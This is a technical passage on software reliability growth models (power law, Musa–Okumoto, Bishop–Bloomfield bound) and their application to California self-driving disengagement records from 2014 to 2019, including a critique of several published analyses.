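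Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attribute the diminishing returns of debugging to such differences between faults. In their example, a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. For a power law, this ratio equals β times the number of failures. Dividing the ratio by the number of failures gives between 0.52 and 0.55 at all ten points they list, so the record behaves much like a power law with β of about 0.53. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mean times are estimates from a growth model, which smooths the data.

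Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, a NASA report that became a journal article in 1986, worked out which distributions of fault rates lead to which growth curves. Suppose a fault has rate r and programmers remove it the first time it appears. The chance that it has appeared by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). The expected number of failures is the sum of these chances over all the faults. If there are many faults, a density g(r) can describe their rates, with g(r)·dr faults between r and r + dr, and the sum becomes an integral over all positive rates:

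M(t) = ∫ (1 − e^(−rt))·g(r) dr

Differentiating with respect to t gives the failure intensity:

dM/dt = ∫ r·e^(−rt)·g(r) dr

Here r is the rate at which a fault causes failures while it is still present, and e^(−rt) is the chance that it is.

R. W. Phillips, also at IBM, had noticed that the number of faults with each rate was proportional to an inverse power of the rate. In symbols, g(r) = c·r^(−β−1), with β between 0 and 1. The intensity is then

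dM/dt = c·∫ r^(−β)·e^(−rt) dr

To find how this depends on t, substitute u = r·t, so that r = u/t and dr = du/t. The powers of t come out of the integral:

dM/dt = c·t^(β−1)·∫ u^(−β)·e^(−u) du = c·Γ(1−β)·t^(β−1)

The remaining integral no longer contains t. It is a fixed number, which mathematicians write as Γ(1−β), and for β = 0.5 it is √π, or about 1.77. Integrating from time zero gives

M(t) = [c·Γ(1−β)/β]·t^β

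This is the power-law process, with a = c·Γ(1−β)/β. Miller also shows that no other density of rates gives exactly the same intensity.

The number of faults with rates above r is (c/β)·r^(−β), which grows without limit as r approaches zero. With β = 0.5, making r a hundred times smaller gives ten times as many faults. The total must be infinite, because a program with N faults can have at most N first appearances, whereas t^β eventually exceeds any number. The program still works because the faults with rates below r have a combined rate of c·r^(1−β)/(1−β), which shrinks to zero with r as long as β is below 1. The mechanism cannot produce a rising intensity in any case, because removing faults only lowers it.

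As in Jelinski and Moranda's model, the failures from a fixed list of faults are not exactly a Poisson process. They form a nonhomogeneous Poisson process if the faults' rates are themselves the points of a Poisson process. Miller argues that the two cases would be hard to tell apart from one debugging record of a moderately large program.

### Where the curve bends

Real programs have finitely many faults. Take one with 462 faults, whose rates per hour are:

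- 1 fault at 1
- 3 at 0.1
- 10 at 0.01
- 32 at 0.001
- 100 at 0.0001
- 316 at 0.00001

Each tenfold drop in the rate multiplies the number of faults by about √10, which matches β = 0.5. The corresponding power law is M(t) = 1.54·√t. The last column of the table gives the log-log slope between each row and the one before it.

| Operating hours | Expected faults found | Power law | Apparent β |
|---|---|---|---|
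| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | – |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 14.7 | 15.4 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 46.9 | 48.7 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 139 | 154 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 346 | 487 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 462 | 1,540 | 0.13 |

From hour 10 to hour 10,000, the two curves stay within about 12% of each other. Before hour 10, the program fails less often than the power law predicts, because it has no faults with rates above 1 per hour and so its intensity starts at a finite value. Later, the program's curve also departs from the power law once testing has lasted long enough to reach the rarest faults. The power law is a good approximation only for times well above 1 divided by the highest fault rate and well below 1 divided by the lowest.

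By hour 10,000, the log-log plot has been nearly straight over a thousandfold increase in time, and 70% of the faults are still in the program. A straight line therefore cannot show how many faults remain, or even whether the number is finite. After the plot bends, the power law underestimates the mean time between failures. At hour 100,000 it gives 411 hours, while the true value is 860.

Adams's table follows a power law only roughly. Neighbouring classes differ in rate by a factor of about 3.2, so under Phillips's rule the number of faults should rise by the same factor from each class to the next rarer one. The actual factor is about 2.5 among the most frequent faults but 1.2 between the two rarest classes. If 1,000 faults had rates distributed as in the table, and IBM removed each fault for all customers as soon as anyone encountered it, customers would find 46 in the first 10 years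 of combined use, 191 in the first 100 and 551 in the first 1,000. The apparent β would fall from 0.62 over the first tenfold increase in use to 0.46 over the second. Some of the departure from a power law may be due to the reporting, since the rarest faults were the least likely to have affected a customer by 1980.

Other programs had a different pattern. In debugging experiments that Miller cites, researchers estimated each fault's rate by running the same program many times from its original state. The rates formed a roughly geometric series, so each tenfold range of rates contained about the same number of faults. With that pattern, the expected number of faults found grows like the logarithm of time, as in Musa and Okumoto's model. Miller places both patterns in a single family, which also includes the equal-fault models as a limiting case.

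The same family explains why starting the clock late distorts β. A fault with rate r survives B hours of debugging with probability e^(−Br), so most of the frequent faults are gone before the record begins.

### A bound that needs no fitted shape

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a limit on the failure rate in 1996 that holds for any distribution of fault rates. At time t, a fault with rate r contributes r·e^(−rt) to the expected intensity. A frequent fault contributes little because someone has probably removed it already, and a rare one because it hardly ever causes a failure. The largest contribution comes from a fault with r = 1/t, and it equals 1/(e·t), where e is 2.718. For N initial faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

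N/(e·t)

and the mean time between failures is at least e·t/N. The only input is the number of faults, which an engineer might estimate from the size of the program. Ladkin reports that good practice leaves less than one defect per thousand lines, and that one smart-card project of 100,000 lines had 0.04 per thousand. A program of that size with one defect per thousand lines would have N = 100, and after 10,000 hours of use its mean time between failures should be at least 272 hours. With 0.04 per thousand, N is 4 and the minimum is about 6,800 hours. These counts include only the defects that someone found, so the true N may be higher, and the bound is conservative only if N isn't too low.

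The actual failure rate reaches the bound only if every fault has a rate of exactly 1/t. If the fault rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high, and Bishop and Bloomfield expect it to be within a factor of ten of the actual rate for most realistic software. That expectation is reasonable late in a program's life but can be far off at the start. For the 462-fault program, the bound is 2.6 times the true failure rate at hour 10,000 and about 70 times at hour 10, when most of the faults cause failures much too rarely to matter.

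They compared the bound with several records. For Musa's System 1, they assumed 200 faults, about 1.5 times the number found. This gives a minimum mean time between failures of about 1,200 seconds at the end of the record, compared with the 1,760 seconds observed over the last 20 failures. Earlier in the test, the observed mean sometimes fell below the bound. For a telephone exchange called Tropico-R, the mean time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum. The predictions came within a factor of three when they added a measurement of the initial failure rate and assumed that the fault rates followed a gamma distribution. These comparisons support the shape of the bound better than its use in forecasting, because the assumed numbers of faults came from the records, whereas a forecast would have to estimate the number of faults before the failures occurred.

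### Bad fixes, updates and changing use

The power law still holds if some fixes do nothing. If each attempt removes a fault with probability p, the fault causes 1/p failures on average before it is gone, and its chance of surviving to time t is e^(−prt). Putting this into the derivation multiplies M(t) by p^(β−1) and leaves β unchanged. With β = 0.5 and fixes that work half the time, the program has 41% more failures by any given time than it would with perfect fixes, but its log-log plot has the same slope. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is also multiplied by a constant, d, if a fault has to cause d failures before programmers correct it.

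Fixes that introduce new faults are a greater danger. Cobb and Mills write that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts at a fix, although Adams's summary of the study says only that fixes can cause additional problems. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a single bad fix can do unlimited harm, so in a safety-critical system each fix needs a long period of failure-free use before anyone can rely on it. If a fix introduces a fault at time s, the bound on that fault's contribution at a later time t is 1/(e·(t − s)). This is very large just after the fix and close to the bound for an original fault once t is much larger than s.

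Bishop and Bloomfield apply the same reasoning to functional upgrades. That works for an occasional upgrade, but frequent upgrades, like those to driving software, can change the shape of the curve. Suppose a program starts with M(t) = √t, and every 1,000 hours an update adds as many faults as the original program had, with the same spread of failure rates. The expected failures in successive 1,000-hour periods are 32, 45, 55 and 63. Although programmers are successfully debugging every batch, a power law through the totals at 1,000 and 4,000 hours has β = 1.31. If each update adds only a tenth as many faults, the count falls from 32 to 16 in the second period and then stays at about 14 to 15 through the tenth. A β near 1 can therefore mean that programmers are removing faults about as fast as updates add them.

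Each fault's rate depends on how often users supply the input that triggers it, so changes in use undermine the assumption that the rate is constant. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large operating system for two years after release and found that the mix of conditions that turned faults into failures changed. If customers begin to use a neglected feature, faults that rarely caused failures can suddenly cause them often, and data from earlier use are little help in predicting how often. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

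The bound can apply again if the changes eventually average out. When a program enters a new mode of use, the faults specific to that mode have had no testing, so the failure rate jumps and then declines again. After users have covered all the modes, the original bound applies to the total time. This can take a long time. Tropico-R's mean time between failures was still dropping to low values after extensive use, apparently because engineers kept installing exchanges at new sites with different configurations and traffic.

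## California's early self-driving records, 2014 to 2018

California made self-driving test records public while companies were still rewriting their software. The state's testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014 (California Code of Regulations, tit. 13 § 227.00, history note), and every company with a permit then had to report each year to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Researchers soon used these reports to study whether the cars were improving. Some drew the log-log plot used in hardware engineering, and others fitted growth curves from software engineering.

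### What the reports contain

The reports count disengagements. As it stood in 2024, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology is detected or when safe operation requires the test driver to take over immediately. For each disengagement, the company had to describe the location and cause and state whether the car or a person had initiated it. The company also had to list the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

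*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2016. Nissan reported one disengagement in which a software module froze and another in which the car did not detect the vehicle ahead. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, blamed one on a reckless road user, and Volkswagen blamed one on a watchdog error, meaning that a timer had found part of the computer system unresponsive. Each of these adds one to the count, although some may have been much more dangerous than others.

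Researchers cannot tell from an entry what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. The reports also omit the mileage at which each disengagement occurred, so researchers know only the monthly number of disengagements and the monthly mileage. Companies do not have to report the software version or describe the miles that passed without trouble. If a company moves its tests from quiet streets to busy ones, its cars will seem to have got worse.

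Companies also counted different things as disengagements. All of Volkswagen's disengagements were automatic, while drivers initiated about half of those at Waymo, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan. Bosch and GM Cruise, the self-driving arm of General Motors, classified all of theirs as planned tests. Banerjee and colleagues took this to mean that the companies had planned the tests but not the disengagements. The definition allows these differences because each company has to judge what safe operation requires. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is broader than the rule's text supports.

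### Duane's plot under another name

Banerjee and colleagues collected reports of 5,328 disengagements over 1,116,605 miles. For each company with enough data, they plotted cumulative disengagements against cumulative miles on log-log axes and fitted a straight line. For a power law, the slope of the line is β. The method is Duane's, with miles in place of operating hours and the count in place of the average failure rate, though they do not cite him. They also plotted the log of disengagements per mile against the log of cumulative miles, where the slope is −α, as on Duane's plot. Across all the companies, the correlation between these two logs was −0.87.

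Banerjee and colleagues expected a mature car's line to flatten. Waymo's had not, so they concluded that even Waymo was still in a "burn-in" phase. They read the slope as the disengagement rate, but on log-log axes it is the exponent of the power law. A line with a slope of 0.34 never flattens, yet the rate along it falls by a factor of 4.6 with every tenfold increase in miles. The slope shows how much the rate changes for a given proportional increase in miles, but not whether the rate is high or low.

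The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of β for six companies, based on the paper's annual totals. Each estimate is the slope between the company's total after its first report and its total after its second.

| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles, first report | Disengagements per 1,000 miles, second report | β from the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 589 | 499 | 0.87 |
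| Bosch | 668 | 1,467 | 1.66 |
| Delphi | 24 | 54 | 2.03 |
| GM Cruise | 473 | 15 | 0.21 |
| Nissan | 71 | 7 | 0.18 |
| Waymo | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Two totals always lie on some power law, so these values can't test the model. They also use the first report as the starting point, although Google's programme was already years old by then. Even so, the growth slopes for Cruise and Nissan, about 0.8, are well above the 0.6 that NIST considers close to the best in hardware testing. Better software may not fully explain this, because Cruise's first report covers only 285 miles, and a change in route or reporting practice could have a large effect on so short a record.

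The paper's text lists Volkswagen, Bosch and GM Cruise as the companies whose rates did not decline, but this does not match its table of totals. In the table, only Bosch's and Delphi's rates more than doubled. Cruise's fell by 97%, and Volkswagen has figures for only one of the two reports. Bosch attributed its disengagements to planned experiments in which engineers deliberately introduce faults. If so, its β of 1.66 may reflect how hard the engineers were trying to break the system more than how well it drove. The paper gives no such explanation for Delphi.

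### Why the correlation of −0.87 proves so little

Mileage appears in both variables that Banerjee and colleagues correlated, because disengagements per mile is a count divided by miles. Reducing each of the eight companies they analysed to a single point, based on its total disengagements and total miles, shows how much this matters. These points contain no information about change over time, yet the correlation between log rate and log miles is −0.92, with a slope of −1.02. Without Waymo, by far the largest programme, the correlation is −0.81.

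This is because the number of disengagements was almost unrelated to the miles driven. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, and Waymo reported 464 in 1,060,200. Across the eight companies, the correlation between log disengagements and log miles is only −0.05. When a count is unrelated to miles, dividing it by miles gives a rate that falls steeply as miles increase, whether or not any company has improved.

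Pooling the companies' data makes this worse. In the aircraft air conditioner example, differences in failure rate between systems did not distort β as long as they were unrelated to how long each system was observed. Here the two were closely related. Waymo drove 95% of the miles and had the lowest rate, while Mercedes-Benz and Bosch drove 0.4% of the miles and had 64% of the disengagements. The pooled β therefore doesn't describe any car. It is 0.69 when all the companies' totals for the two reports are added up, and 0.41 without Bosch, which drove less than 0.2% of the miles.

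The correlation's p-value, 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶, is no more helpful. It assumes independent points, but each point on a cumulative plot includes the data from earlier points, and cars in the same fleet are likely to share software and improve or deteriorate together.

Banerjee and colleagues also fitted a separate line to each company's rate, which avoids the pooling problem. Companies with high rates seemed to improve more over the same distance, and Banerjee and colleagues suggested that these companies were fixing the easy problems first. That may be true, but a power law predicts the same pattern even if every company has the same β. With β = 0.5, a company's disengagement rate falls by 29% between 1,000 and 2,000 miles, but by only 0.05% over the 1,000 miles after its first million.

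The more persuasive evidence of improvement comes from Waymo alone. The median disengagement rate of its cars fell nearly eightfold over the three calendar years in the data, and the differences between cars shrank. Most other companies' medians also fell, but the differences between their cars grew, so their worst cars did not clearly improve.

### Two software curves for Waymo and Cruise

Merkel analyzed the companies separately and fitted growth curves to the two with the most testing, Waymo and Cruise. By the end of the 2017 reports, Waymo had driven more than 1.4 million miles and Cruise about 141,000. Merkel chose the Musa–Okumoto and Gompertz models because they had fitted best in an earlier comparison of software projects, and did not try a power law.

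Merkel fitted each curve to the cumulative number of disengagements at the end of each month and measured the fit by the standard error of estimate, which is roughly the typical distance, in disengagements, between the curve and the monthly points.

| Fit | Waymo | GM Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Musa–Okumoto, all months | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| Gompertz, all months | 5.70 | 7.55 |
| Musa–Okumoto, first two-thirds of months | 2.87 | 2.77 |
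| Gompertz, first two-thirds of months | no solution | no solution |

Merkel saw no sign in either record of the early rise in failures that the Gompertz model allows, and thought such a rise unlikely in road tests. The result therefore favours curves whose intensity falls from the start. A power law with β below 1 also has this property, but the comparison did not include one, so it is unknown whether it would have done as well as Musa–Okumoto.

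The power law and the Musa–Okumoto model are hard to distinguish at these distances. If both curves pass exactly through Waymo's totals of 341 disengagements at 424,332 miles and 464 at 1,060,200, the power law predicts about 45 more disengagements by 1.4 million miles and Musa–Okumoto about 38. That difference is roughly as large as the chance variation in a Poisson count of that size. By 10 million miles, the power law predicts 523 disengagements beyond the 464 and Musa–Okumoto 316, so the choice of model matters a great deal for a long forecast.

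Merkel fitted cumulative totals by ordinary least squares, which makes the curves look more certain than they are, just as it does on a Duane plot. The confidence bands around them are therefore probably too narrow. Merkel used least squares because the published likelihood for Musa–Okumoto requires the distance between individual disengagements, which the companies did not report. Monthly totals are enough, though. If the company reported nᵢ disengagements in month i, and mᵢ is the increase in M(t) over that month's miles, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

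ln L = Σ (nᵢ·ln mᵢ − mᵢ)

Maximising this would have used each month's disengagements only once, and it works as well for a power law as for the two software models.

To test the forecasts, Merkel fitted the curves to the first two-thirds of the months and compared them with the rest. Musa–Okumoto predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, but both forecasts were broadly consistent with what happened. Cruise's was harder to forecast because the last third of the months covered a much larger share of its miles. Cruise drove more in California towards the end of the record, while Waymo drove less. Merkel gives no separate error for the forecast months, so it is hard to judge from the figures of 2.87 and 2.77 how well the curves predicted disengagements.

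California miles may not measure how much debugging a company has done. Waymo also tested in simulators, on private grounds and in Arizona, where it did not have to disclose disengagements, and fixes from this testing presumably reached the California cars. Merkel suggests that simulation may still depend on road testing, because engineers often simulate variations of situations that first caused a disengagement on the road. If so, road miles could still be a reasonable measure of debugging effort. Merkel leaves the question open because the companies published little about their other testing.

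### The Duane model among eight forecasters

A year later, Zhao and colleagues tested eight growth models, including a power law, on 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months, using a software package called PETERS. They show results for five: Goel–Okumoto, Musa–Okumoto, the Duane model (the power law), Littlewood's model with unequal faults, and an older model by Littlewood and Verrall in which each fix changes the failure rate by an uncertain amount. After every disengagement, each model predicted the median distance to the next one.

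PETERS needs the distances between disengagements, so Zhao and colleagues had to simulate them. They placed each month's disengagements at random over that month's miles, as a constant-rate Poisson process would, and repeated this to check whether the results depended on the particular draw. This is a sensible approach, but it limits what the test can show. With about ten disengagements a month, most of the distances the models had to predict were simulated. If three disengagements had happened at the same junction on one afternoon, the procedure would have spread them over the month. The comparison can therefore show whether a model followed the trend from month to month, but not whether disengagements within a month occurred independently.

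Of the original forecasts, Goel–Okumoto's was the most optimistic and the two Littlewood models' were the most pessimistic. Most of the models were consistently biased in one direction or the other when checked against the later disengagements. Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated, which agrees with Merkel's choice.

Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated every model, using its past errors to correct its next forecast. This removed much of the bias from most of them and brought the predictions closer together. Musa–Okumoto had little bias to remove and became slightly more pessimistic. After recalibration, four of the five models, including Duane, roughly agreed. Goel–Okumoto was still more optimistic, and from about the 400th disengagement onwards the other four all predicted better than it did, by the same margin.

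The Duane model did better here than on the software records of the 1970s and 1980s, where it never ranked first and often came close to last. But it tied with three models that make different assumptions about faults, and only after recalibration, which corrected its predictions using its own past errors. The Waymo data therefore suggest that a recalibrated power law can be as useful as its competitors for predicting the next disengagement, but they give no particular reason to believe that disengagements follow a power law.

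The four models estimate that the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles by the end of the record. If the distances are roughly exponentially distributed, the average is about 10,000 to 11,500 miles.

### Fewer disengagements and safer cars

Merkel argues cautiously that a falling disengagement rate is connected to improving safety. Crashes are too rare to establish a trend, and many are the fault of other drivers. Disengagements are much more common, and their rate plausibly rises and falls with the rate of crashes the car would have caused without a driver. A company also has to eliminate nearly all disengagements, even the overcautious ones, before it can remove the driver, because passengers are unlikely to accept a ride that would have alarmed a professional.

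Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reject using disengagements to infer safety. Their first objection concerns the test drivers, some of whom take over because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic or because the ride is uncomfortable. These interventions inflate the count. The record also omits dangers that neither the car nor the driver notices and that, by luck, come to nothing.

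Errors of this kind distort a trend mainly when their rate changes, which it probably does as the car improves. Suppose a fleet's drivers make one necessary and five unnecessary interventions every 10,000 miles. As they learn to trust the car, the unnecessary ones drop to 0.5 per 10,000 miles. Disengagements then fall from 6 to 1.5 per 10,000 miles, a decline of 75%, although the car has not changed. For comparison, Waymo's rate fell by 76% between its first two reports. If the drivers also become less attentive and begin to miss real hazards, disengagements fall further while the danger increases.

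Banerjee and colleagues found some evidence that drivers' attention declined. Drivers tended to take longer to assume control as cumulative miles increased, but the correlations were weak (0.19 at Waymo and 0.11 at Mercedes-Benz). Some of the timings are also unreliable. Volkswagen reported one reaction time of nearly four hours, which the researchers suspected was a mistake.

The crash records don't show an improvement like the one in disengagements. Waymo reported one crash per 47,000 miles in its first report and one per 40,000 in its second, but with only 9 and 16 crashes, the difference could easily be chance. The software may still have become safer. Most crashes in the data were minor, and often another driver had misread what the self-driving car was about to do. Test drivers also prevented some crashes by taking over. But it would take other evidence to show that the cars became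 less dangerous as disengagements fell.

A second objection from Zhao and colleagues is that reliability can grow on average even if some updates make it worse. Safety depends on the software now on the road, but a growth model predicts its performance from that of earlier versions. Suppose the model predicts a median of 7,500 miles to the next disengagement, but the latest update has made the car disengage ten times as often, so the true median is 750 miles. A disengagement within 750 miles would not be conclusive evidence that the update was bad, since it would happen about 7% of the time even if the car had not changed. A long record also makes the fitted curve slow to respond to a bad update, though it makes the curve more precise. Adding one recent disengagement to a record of 528 raises the current rate in a fitted power law by about 0.4%.

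Judging companies by their disengagements would also give them an incentive to lower the number, which they could do without improving the car. Merkel warns about this, as do Zhao and colleagues. Merkel gives the example of a company that tells its drivers not to intervene in marginal situations, which would improve its figures but make the tests more dangerous.

California has since abandoned disengagement reporting. In April 2026 the DMV announced new rules that instead require data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to the DMV's statement of reasons, disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had opposed an expansion of the old reports and argued that other measures were more closely related to safety. The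 system-failure reports cover only cases where the driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. This should exclude many unnecessary interventions, but the reports will still miss hazards that nobody noticed. The change also breaks the series, so a drop in the count at the changeover would not show that the cars had improved.

### Planning the next tests

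Zhao and colleagues still recommend growth models for planning road tests. A test manager may need to know how far the cars must drive to produce enough new disengagements for the engineers to study. After its second report, Waymo had recorded 464 disengagements in 1,060,200 miles. At the latest annual rate, 50 more would take another 258,000 miles. A power law through Waymo's two totals gives 377,000 miles, because under it disengagements keep getting rarer. If the power law held, a manager who assumed a constant rate would plan about a third too few miles.

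The forecast for such a plan has to predict how many disengagements drivers will report under the same test practices, including unnecessary ones, but it doesn't have to measure safety. Errors soon show up in new data, and they usually result in a test that runs too long or ends too early. If the company changes its routes, driver instructions or definition of a disengagement, the forecast needs revision even if the software stays the same.

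In 2020 Zhao and colleagues also considered using a growth model to supply a prior belief about the rate of hazardous situations, which analysts could then combine with later failure-free driving in a separate safety calculation. Analysts would first have to remove spurious disengagements from the logs and find the hazards that drivers missed. The model would also need a record of accuracy at high confidence levels, with its 99% limits holding about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked growth models at that level, and doing so takes a lot of data, because even 528 predictions should produce only about five cases beyond a correct 99% limit.

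## Four self-driving fleets, vehicle by vehicle, 2017 to 2019

Until December 2017, companies testing in California reported disengagements only as monthly totals, so Zhao and colleagues had to simulate the distances between them. Later reports give the date of each disengagement and identify the car. Hong and colleagues analysed the first two years of these records, through November 2019. Of the 34 companies that reported disengagements in this period, they chose four that had tested extensively: Waymo, Cruise, and two smaller developers, Pony AI and Zoox. They released a preprint in 2021 and published the final version in 2022, with Jie Min as first author.

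| Fleet | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove almost 28 times as far as Zoox. Few cars drove for the whole two years. The average Waymo car was active for about 13 of the 24 months, and the average Cruise car for seven.

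The cleaned records are now in DR-AIR, a public repository. Zheng, Clark and colleagues set it up because companies rarely share reliability data (*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, 2025). One file lists the disengagements by company, car and date, and another gives each car's monthly mileage, which is the measure of exposure needed to calculate a failure rate. The repository also has a file of AI incidents, taken mostly from news reports, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it because the number of systems in use is unknown.

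### A rate per mile that changes with the date

Hong and colleagues model the failure intensity of car i as

λ_i(t) = λ0(t)·x_i(t)

where t is the number of days since 1 December 2017 and x_i(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles. The baseline intensity λ0(t) is the expected number of disengagements per thousand miles on day t, and all cars in a fleet share it. If λ0 is 0.1, a car that drives 100 miles that day has an expected 0.01 disengagements. Because the companies reported mileage by month, Hong and colleagues spread each car's monthly total evenly over the days.

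Here a car's miles determine how much opportunity it has to fail, but the rate per mile changes with calendar time. This can give a different shape for the same fleet than the earlier plots of disengagements against cumulative miles. Suppose disengagements follow a power law in cumulative miles with β = 0.75, and the fleet's cumulative mileage grows with the square of time. The rate per mile is then proportional to miles^(−0.25), or t^(−0.5), so the shape on the calendar scale is 0.5. The shape also depends on setting time zero at December 2017, when some of these programmes were already years old.

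The likelihood has the same structure as Crow's. For each car, it multiplies the intensities on the days when disengagements happened by the probability of none at any other time:

L = Π_i { [Π_j λ_i(t_ij)]·exp[−Λ_i(τ)] }

Here t_ij is the day of car i's j-th disengagement, τ is day 730, and Λ_i(τ) is the car's expected total. Taking logarithms and dropping the terms that do not depend on the baseline gives

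ln L = Σ_k ln λ0(t_k) − Σ_m X_m·[Λ0(end of month m) − Λ0(start of month m)]

where k runs over all the fleet's disengagements, X_m is the fleet's combined daily mileage in month m, and Λ0 is the accumulated baseline intensity. The second formula no longer mentions individual cars. Estimating a shared baseline therefore requires only the dates of the disengagements and the fleet's monthly mileage. The records of individual cars matter for testing whether some cars were worse than others and for estimating the uncertainty.

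Hong and colleagues tried three of the standard software curves for Λ0: Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz (shifted so that it starts at zero) and the finite-failure Weibull model, θ1·[1 − exp(−θ2·t^θ3)]. They call the last one "Weibull", but it isn't the power-law process.

To check these curves, they also fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces:

Λ0(t) = Σ c_l·γ_l(t), with every c_l ≥ 0

Each γ_l(t) is a fixed curve that starts at zero and never falls. The weights c_l cannot be negative, so the weighted sum never falls either, as a cumulative count requires. The pieces meet at dates chosen so that each interval between dates contains the same number of disengagements, which lets the curve change shape more often when disengagements are frequent.

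### Comparing the curves

A model with more parameters can usually get closer to the data, even if it is only following chance fluctuations. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compensates for this by adding a penalty of two points per parameter:

AIC = 2·(number of parameters) − 2·ln L

A lower value is better, and only differences between models fitted to the same data are meaningful. For two models with the same number of parameters, a difference of 2 means that the data are e (about 2.7) times as likely under the better model, and a difference of 10 means about 150 times as likely.

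| Model | Waymo | Cruise | Pony AI | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musa–Okumoto | 2769.78 | 2051.27 | 499.79 | 687.69 |
| Gompertz | 2769.70 | 2047.42 | 504.56 | 689.55 |
| Finite-failure Weibull | 2770.60 | 2048.28 | 498.73 | 689.38 |
| Spline | 2756.21 | 2046.09 | 479.73 | 688.78 |

For Waymo, the three standard curves are within a point of one another, so the data hardly distinguish them. The finite-failure Weibull model was the best of the three only for Pony AI, where it scored about one point better than Musa–Okumoto but 19 points worse than the spline. The spline's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated because Hong and colleagues used AIC to choose its number of pieces, trying up to 17 interior joins for Waymo and Cruise. AIC's penalty covers the parameters in the chosen curve but not the search for it.

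The best Musa–Okumoto fit for Zoox was a straight line, with a constant rate of 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles. A constant-rate model would fit equally well with one fewer parameter, so its AIC would be 685.69, lower than any value in the Zoox column.

In Hong and colleagues' Gompertz fit, Waymo's rate starts at 0.076 per thousand miles, rises to 0.094 after about eight months and falls to 0.056 by the end of the two years. They describe it more simply, as starting near 0.1 and falling. The early rise is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the Gompertz parameter k, 0.03 to 0.53, includes values for which the rate falls from the beginning. Cruise's improvement is much clearer, with a fitted rate that drops from 0.23 to 0.046.

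They did not test a two-parameter power law, but their results limit how well it could have done. The power law is a limiting case of the finite-failure Weibull model, so it cannot fit better, but it has one fewer parameter. Its AIC can be at most two points lower, assuming the software found the best finite-failure fit. The power law could still have narrowly beaten all three standard curves on every fleet. But even in the best case, its AIC would be 12 points higher than the spline's for Waymo and 17 points higher for Pony AI. For Zoox, it would at least match Musa–Okumoto, because a power law with β = 1 is a constant rate.

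### Pony AI's curve and its first two cars

For Pony AI, the finite-failure Weibull estimates are θ1 = 817, θ2 = 0.0474 and θ3 = 0.63. The value of θ3 looks like the β of a typical hardware growth programme, but the curve is not close to a power law. At day 730,

θ2·730^θ3 = 0.0474·63.8 ≈ 3.0

so the curve has reached 1 − e^(−3.0), or about 95%, of its ceiling. A power law with the same early behaviour would give 2.1 disengagements per thousand miles on that day, compared with 0.10 for the fitted curve.

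The fitted rate also eventually falls too fast for any power law to match. A power-law intensity is proportional to t^(β−1) with β positive, so it always falls more slowly than 1/t. The finite model's rate falls faster than 1/t once θ2·t^θ3 exceeds 1, which for Pony AI happens around day 126. After that, θ3 is a poor guide to how fast the cars were improving. The 95% interval for θ3, from 0.38 to 1.04, also includes 1, the value at which the model becomes Goel–Okumoto.

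The ceiling of 817 is the number of disengagements expected from a hypothetical car that drove 1,000 miles every day from December 2017 onwards, not an estimate of the number of faults in Pony AI's software. The real fleet had 43 disengagements.

Much of the curve's steep early decline depends on very little driving. In the first 200 days, all of Pony AI's disengagements came from two cars that averaged about 10 miles a day each. At that pace, the two would have covered about 4,000 miles, or 2% of the fleet's total. Many disengagements in so few miles produce a very high rate, and the fitted rate then falls sharply as the rest of the fleet starts to contribute.

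The software may have improved greatly during this time, but the two cars may also have been unusually troublesome, or their drivers may have tested them on harder routes. Later driving by other cars doesn't separate these explanations. Similarly, retiring unreliable aircraft can make a fleet seem to improve.

### Differences between cars

Hong and colleagues tested whether some cars were persistently worse than others by giving each car a random multiplier with mean 1 and variance δ, then comparing the likelihoods with and without the multipliers. Lindqvist used the same kind of frailty model for air conditioners.

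| Fleet | Estimated δ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.0001 | 0.97 |
| Cruise | 0.0000 | 1.00 |
| Pony AI | 0.0000 | 0.72 |
| Zoox | 0.0197 | 0.88 |

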